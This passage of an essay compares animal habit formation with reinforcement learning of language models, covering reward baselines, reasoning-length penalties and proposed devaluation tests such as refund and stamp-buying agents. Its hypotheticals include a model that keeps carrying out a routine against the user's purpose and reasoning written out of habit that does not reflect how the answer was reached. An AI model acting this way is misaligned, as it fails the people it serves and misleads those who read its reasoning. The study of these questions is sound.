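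| Predictability of reward | No reward, only prediction error | Limited, as people disagree | Developer's choice of difficulty | Developer's choice | Usually low at the start of a task |
| Delay before feedback | None | Until the reply ends | Until the answer ends | Often many steps | Varies with the task |
| Choice among outcomes | None | Mainly higher or lower ratings | Mainly right or wrong | Developer's choice | Often, but all count as one kind of reward |
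| Changing goals | No assigned goal | New requests, but always rated for approval | New problems, but always scored for correctness | Often a new instruction for each task | The rewarded action changes between tasks |
| Change with reliable cues | Topics change, and earlier text is a useful cue | Requests change, and the prompt states them | Problems change, and the prompt states them | Tasks change, but tool results can mislead | Tasks change, and recent rewards are the cue |
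| Cost of planning | Little extra cost within a step | Developer's choice of charge for length | Developer's choice of charge for length | Developer's choice, plus time limits | Usually little extra cost within a step |
| Repetition | Vast amounts of text; developer's choice of repeats | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Many episodes from one family of tasks |

Long tasks that involve using tools have the most features that should favour goal-directed control. Training on a narrow set of checkable problems is closer to the conditions that produce habit in rats. But similar features don't always have similar effects.

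Reward in machine learning is normally a single number, whereas a rat can tell grain from sugar. A network might get one point for fixing a program and one for booking a flight, but both points affect the update to its weights in the same way. In this respect the network is more like a rat whose two levers earn the same food, an arrangement that usually allows habits to form. The network can distinguish the two outcomes only if its inputs are different for each.

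Predictable reward also works differently. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline, b, from the reward, which changes the earlier formula to

Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

If b is the model's average reward on a problem and the model succeeds on half its attempts, r − b is 0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. If the model always succeeds, r − b is 0 and its weights stop changing. In Bouton's account, a rat that is certain of its reward stops attending to its own behaviour, which becomes a habit. If a network was planning when its success became certain, this formula would not train it to stop.

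Real training usually includes other pressures, such as penalties on large weights or new tasks that use the same weights. Singh and colleagues' transformers also kept changing strategy long after they became accurate, because their error never reached zero. Whether long practice turns a network's planning into habit therefore depends on what keeps changing its weights.

Delayed rewards are a problem for networks as well as animals. A rat may fail to connect a pellet with a lever press 20 seconds earlier. A training program can keep an exact record of every step, but it is still hard to work out which steps deserve the credit. If a method credits all 1,000 steps of a successful attempt equally, it reinforces useless steps along with useful ones. Over many attempts the useful steps should stand out, but some useless routines could survive for a long time.

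### One narrow task or many changing ones

Suppose a company trains a model only to handle refund requests at a single shop. The rule is always to approve requests made within 30 days of purchase and refuse the rest, and each correct decision earns a reward of 1. After 100,000 requests, the model can earn full reward with a routine that checks the date and presses one of two buttons, so the task doesn't require it to represent what a refund is for.

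The company could test this model by showing it a notice that the payment system is sending all refunds to the wrong people. A model that acts for the outcome would stop approving refunds, while one following the date-checking routine would keep approving them. Comparing the model with a less-trained copy, as in Schulz and Scheuber's design, would help show whether practice was responsible for any continued approvals.

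Suppose the company trains a second model, also for 100,000 attempts, but each attempt randomly pairs one of 1,000 sets of tools with one of 1,000 goals stated in the instruction. The attempts would cover only about 9.5 per cent of the million possible combinations, so a model that stored a separate response for each combination it had tried would have none for more than nine in ten new tasks. But each set of tools and each goal would come up 100 times on average. A model that learned what the tools do and what the goals require could combine this knowledge, which Papineau's apple-shaking primate couldn't do.

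The second programme gives more reason to expect goal-directed control, but heuristics might still be enough. If "find the cheapest" always means sorting a list by price, one rule works with hundreds of toolsets. The instruction then triggers the routine, much as a tone can trigger a rat's lever press. A model can therefore act differently after different instructions without predicting the results of its actions.

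A better test would keep the instruction the same and change what an action leads to. After training, the company could ask the model for the cheapest supplier as usual, but include a document showing that this supplier never delivers. If the model had never needed to check deliveries before, avoiding that supplier would be evidence that it was acting for the outcome. The company would have to make sure that training included no similar example, which is difficult with a model that has read a great deal of human text.

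### The cost of planning

In Keramati and colleagues' theory, habit takes over because an animal gives up reward while it plans. That reason doesn't apply within a single step of a standard transformer. For a given length of input, the network does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether it is completing a common phrase or choosing a chess move, so it saves no time by not planning.

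A network still has to fit planning into a limited number of layers, and the weights used for planning may be needed for something else. These limits could stop the network from learning to plan, or restrict how far it looks ahead. But using an existing plan takes no longer in a familiar task than in a new one, so there is less reason for habit to take over with practice.

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can use more steps on harder problems, and developers can subtract from its reward for each token it writes. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, 2,000 tokens of reasoning lower the reward by 0.2.

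| Stage of training | Chance of success without reasoning | Chance of success with reasoning | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Late | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 |

With these invented values, training would favour reasoning at first and direct answers later, for the same reason that practice leads to habit in Keramati and colleagues' model. Without a penalty for length, training would continue to favour reasoning as long as it improved the answers even slightly. Developers can therefore influence whether practice makes a model stop reasoning before it answers.

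A model could reason in writing out of habit, producing familiar steps and then giving the answer it would have given anyway. An experimenter could check by changing a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Even if it does, the reasoning would count as planning only if the model used it to compare the results of possible actions.

### What human text adds

Most animals either inherit a response or learn from their own experience what works. A language model has already been trained on descriptions of how people have pursued all sorts of goals when reinforcement learning begins. Those descriptions influence what the model does, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces.

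Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, with five options at each step. A network that chooses at random will succeed about once in 9.8 million attempts, so training will probably find an easier trick first. If pretraining has made each correct step 80 per cent likely, the model will succeed about once in nine attempts, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the whole sequence. The argument that training finds simple routines before plans is therefore weaker for language models than for squirrels or networks trained from scratch.

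In *The space of minds*, Karpathy draws a contrast much like Drexler's. He argues that selection gave animals strong drives for power, status and self-preservation, while language models mainly learn to imitate human text.

Hubinger and colleagues noted that predicting people can require reasoning about their goals, and the response to Pope suggests that GPT-4 already simulated goal-seeking people for this reason. A network can simulate a character's plans without choosing its own outputs to achieve the character's goals, just as a novelist can write a villain's plans without sharing the villain's goals.

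Butlin describes how prediction could become part of an agent. A chatbot could choose replies for their effects if it could predict how a user would respond to each one and judge which resulting conversations were better. Pretraining supplies much of the ability to predict, and reinforcement learning over whole conversations could teach the chatbot to judge them. That training could also reinforce phrases that users tend to like, without teaching the chatbot to predict users' responses.

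### Goals that come from instructions

The pellet that rewarded a hungry rat's lever pressing during training is also the outcome the rat may want during the test. A user might ask a language model for a cheap flight, but the model's behaviour was reinforced in training by a score. The user can change the goal to a train ticket in one sentence, without changing the model's weights or anything that training reinforced.

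Chai and Railton note that natural agents, including humans, form and change their final goals as well as their plans, whereas people set most of the final goals of current AI agents. A model could therefore plan flexibly for each goal it receives, but accept new goals as a trained response.

For example, a user might tell a model to buy stamps every Monday for a batch of letters. One Monday, the model reads that a courier has already collected the letters. If it acts for the purpose of the instruction, it will check with the user whether stamps are still needed, but if it follows instructions from habit, it will buy them anyway, perhaps after carefully comparing prices. Comparing prices would show that the model can plan the purchase, but not that it takes into account whether the stamps are useful.

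Researchers therefore need to specify which outcome a devaluation test changes. An experimenter can easily make the stamps useless. Devaluing the training score is much harder, because the model may no longer receive a score after its release and, if Turner is right, may never have acted to get one. A model could pass the test for stamps and still have an inflexible habit of following instructions.
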